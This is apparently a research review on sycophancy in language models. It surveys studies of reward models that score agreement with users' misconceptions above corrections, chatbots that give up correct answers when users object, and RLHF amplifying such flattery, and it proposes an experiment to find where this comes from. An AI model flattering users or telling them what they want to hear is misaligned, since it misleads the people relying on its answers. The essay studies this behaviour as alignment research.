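The most studied mistake is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Ajeya Cotra warned in a 2021 essay that training on human approval could produce models that seek approval by giving appealing but flawed answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 response pairs using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and then fitted a logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from those features.

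Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. The regression was 71.3% accurate on held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Much of that accuracy came from GPT-4's pretraining, but none of the 23 features described the rater. At the accuracy these noisy labels allow, predicting raters' choices doesn't seem to require a detailed model of the raters.

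The researchers then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and the reward model scored two responses, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user. It scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the correction usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45% of the time.

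These figures overstate how often the problem would arise in practice. The agreeing responses were the best of 4,096 attempts, as judged by another Anthropic reward model, so they were unusually appealing. The 95% also partly reflects a preference for answers that give reasons, which the bare corrections lacked.

Crowdworkers judged some of the same pairs without access to the internet. They usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Raters and the reward model therefore both made more errors on these, as the rater-model hypothesis predicts. But Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. On the hardest ones, the reward model may have lacked the right answer, as the raters did, so the general-quality explanation also predicts these errors.

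Another result is harder to explain by the reward model's ignorance of which answers are true. When the researchers put a user's request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same model selected fewer sycophantic responses. It must have been able to recognise some truthful answers that it otherwise scored below flattering ones. A reward model that predicts approval would behave this way, because the request changes what the user would approve of. So would a reward model that represents quality well but has learned from its labels to reward agreement.

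### Agreement before preference training

If the preference for agreement comes from pretraining, it should be present before any training on comparisons. A reward model's scores are meaningless before that training, so researchers instead measure how often the language model itself agrees with users.

Perez and colleagues (2022) made the first large measurement of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Their prompts described a user's background and views, then asked a question on which people disagree. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), larger models more often gave the answer the user would prefer. Later papers report the study's finding on reinforcement learning differently. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) says that large pretrained models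 already agreed with users and that reinforcement learning did not change this, while *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) says that reinforcement learning increased agreement.

The 2023 paper tested Google's PaLM models and found that agreement with users rose with model size and rose further with instruction tuning. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist then repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

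In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used published checkpoints to test three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 (3 to 8 billion parameters), after each stage of training. The table averages their results over the three models. In the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%.

| Behaviour | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
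|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Validates the user or avoids a challenge when giving advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the increase in agreement came before preference training. The pretrained models already sided with the user's opinion more than 70% of the time, as one would expect if they had learned from text how to please a reader.

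That reading of the table has at least two problems. First, supervised fine-tuning often uses answers written by other chatbots that had themselves been through preference training, so raters' tastes may have entered at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Second, the preference comparisons did favour sycophancy somewhat, even though the resulting models changed little. When the researchers used the models' internal activations to estimate how sycophantic each training text was, preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three model families.

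Pretraining data may contain chatbot conversations too. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints. Huang and Cai gave each model a verdict on a moral question and measured how much more likely it was to abandon the verdict after a user disagreed than after a neutral remark. For OLMo 3, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of its developers adding instruction data late in pretraining. For the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. K2-Horizon already gave way to disagreement at its earliest published checkpoint. Ordinary web text may therefore be enough to make some models sycophantic, but a pretrained model's sycophancy is weak evidence that it learned about approval from people.

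### Agreement without a rater

A model can also agree with a user for a reason unrelated to approval, because someone who says "I think the answer is B" has provided evidence for B. Yao, Parihar and colleagues placed such claims before multiple-choice questions and measured how much they raised the probability of the suggested answer. In every pretrained model they tested, a claim from a professor raised it more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. That looks more like weighing evidence than flattery, since the professor isn't the person the model is answering.

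Much of the effect didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement of B. A reward model could inherit this tendency to favour whatever the prompt mentions, and so prefer agreement without representing a rater.

The tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers. The pretrained models in Yang, Zehr and colleagues' study gave up correct answers at a high rate, which seems to contradict this result. However, the objections in that study escalated from simple disagreement to arguments with citations, and the pretrained models often wrote malformed replies, which makes their free-form answers hard to judge.

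Which questions a model gives in to pressure on may be more informative than how often it gives in. If a rater model in the backbone determined these errors, chatbots built on the same backbone should tend to make them on the same questions. Huang and Cai used one model's answers to predict how strongly pressure affected a released model on each question. They first accounted for the predictor model's answers without pressure, then measured how much its behaviour under pressure reduced the remaining prediction error. Across six released models, the reduction was at most 15% when the predictor was the pretrained version, compared with 85% to 98% when it was the version saved after preference training. The reduction was up to 44% when the predictor was another model trained from the same base.

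The specific pattern of errors therefore forms mostly after pretraining, which is evidence against the idea that later training merely selects a ready-made predictor. But this result is about chatbots. A backbone could represent what raters would approve of, and a reward model might use that representation even if a chatbot didn't. Nobody seems to have compared reward models from the same backbone question by question.

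### Errors that raters don't make

If a reward model contains a model of the human rater, its judgements should match raters' judgements, including their mistakes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They used GPT-4o to produce two versions of each response that differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair. The researchers then compared the majority choices with those of four reward models trained on Skywork's 80,000 pairs.

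On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

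Bharadwaj and colleagues trace these errors to the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, responses with a list beat responses without one 65.5% of the time, and responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4% of the time. They argue that reward models turn slight imbalances like these into strong preferences.

The strongest support for the label explanation comes from jargon. The reward models preferred it at a rate much closer to the rate in the training data than to the raters' rate. Responses with jargon may have won in training because experts wrote better answers, and the reward models apparently learned to reward the jargon itself. A backbone with a good model of human readers should have predicted that most people dislike needless technical terms.

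The training labels explain the reward models' differences from people less well for length and vagueness, because those features had about the same correlation with the labels as with the new human judgements. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judges, also differed from people most on length and vagueness, although they weren't reward models trained on the Skywork pairs. These errors may come from tendencies that many language models share, or from earlier preference training of the judges and the backbones.

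For sycophancy, the reward models chose the more agreeable version roughly half the time, about as often as people did. But they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreement was unavoidable because a majority based on three judgements per pair is noisy. Even so, the similar rates are weak evidence that reward models and raters make the same errors.

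Labels from language models can contain the same preference for agreement. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on preferences from Google's Gemma, which judged responses according to a written constitution. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight although the constitution explicitly discourages it. Gemma must have already had that preference, but the result can't show whether it came from pretraining or from earlier training on people's preferences.

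### What more labels would do

Collecting more labels from the same raters won't remove the errors they share, whether the reward model inherits a model of the rater or learns everything from labels. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief. The standard error on that share is about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. The extra labels make the estimate of the raters' preference more precise, but they don't make the preference more accurate.

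Reinforcement learning can then magnify the mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that it increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference for agreement corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

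new odds = old odds × exp(β × score gap)

Suppose β, the strength of optimisation, is 5. A chatbot that agreed with the false belief half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterwards. If it agreed only 1% of the time before, the same training would raise that to about 7%.

The rater-model hypothesis makes two distinctive predictions. First, a reward model could copy a mistake that never appeared in its labels, because the backbone had already learned that people make it. Second, a stronger backbone would predict raters' mistakes better, so a developer who moved to a larger one could see accuracy on held-out labels rise while the reward model became more likely to reward flattery. Under the general-quality explanation, a stronger backbone would make the reward model less likely to overrate bad responses, and accuracy on held-out labels might even fall where the raters are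 wrong.

The main reply is that labels can also correct mistakes. Bharadwaj and colleagues built 500 to 1,000 new training pairs for each feature by adding the unwanted feature to rejected responses. After training on these pairs, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for list formatting and sycophancy, which the reward models hadn't favoured more than people did, but those two increases are small enough to be due to chance.

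Training meant to correct a real bias can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues tested recent reward models whose developers had chosen training data to discourage wordiness. Several penalised length so heavily that lengthening a correct mathematics solution could make them score it below a shorter, wrong one. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier work found that balancing training data for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

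These corrections are consistent with the hypothesis, since a rater model learned in pretraining could still be the default that a few hundred well-chosen pairs override. The corrections also show that a developer can change the default, provided that somebody has noticed the mistake. Raters who share the mistake can't supply the correcting labels, so these have to come from experts, answers that a program can check, or pairs built for the purpose.

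### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train reward models on labels that contain no rater mistakes and then test whether the mistakes appear anyway. It could work like this:

1. Collect pairs in which one response is known to be better, and have about 20 people judge each without looking anything up.
2. Set aside as the test set the pairs on which most people choose the worse response, and sort them by the reason, such as flattery, a confident tone or needless detail.
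3. Remove every test pair on which the backbone can't identify the better response when asked directly. This excludes errors that come from shared ignorance, which Sharma and colleagues' test couldn't do.
4. Train reward models on pairs that nearly everyone judged correctly, balanced so that flattering, confident and detailed responses win as often as they lose.
5. Measure how often each reward model makes the raters' mistake on the test pairs.

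If backbones already contain a model of how raters judge, and training on the labels selects it, reward models should repeat the raters' mistakes, and those with larger backbones should do so more often. If backbones instead supply a general sense of quality, reward models should score the better response higher even when raters don't. Errors that differ between model families and don't match the raters' would point to the backbones' own biases. If reward models learn mostly from the labels, they should show no consistent preference for the raters' mistakes.

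A result in favour of quality would not fully rule out the hypothesis. Labels without mistakes fit both kinds of predictor, so training might have selected quality even though the backbone also contained a rater model. A second round could settle this by adding a few hundred pairs in which people mistakenly chose the flattering answer, labelled with those choices. A reward model with access to a rater model should then also start to favour overconfident and needlessly detailed answers, because the same people fall for those. If it had only learned to reward flattery, its other choices should hardly change. A control group trained on the same number of randomly flipped labels would show how much of the change comes from bad labels in general.

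The backbones should have had only pretraining. Pythia would suit this experiment because its training text predates ChatGPT, and testing its saved checkpoints would show when in pretraining any rater model appears. Pythia models may lack the knowledge to pass step 3 on many pairs, though, so the experiment would also need larger recent backbones, even though their training data probably includes chatbot text.

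Collecting the data would be manageable. A test set of 500 pairs would take 10,000 judgements and give a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Training on 2,000 pairs with five judgements each would take another 10,000. The total of 20,000 is less than a third of the number of comparisons OpenAI released from its summarisation study, although finding 500 pairs that fool most people would take additional judgements.
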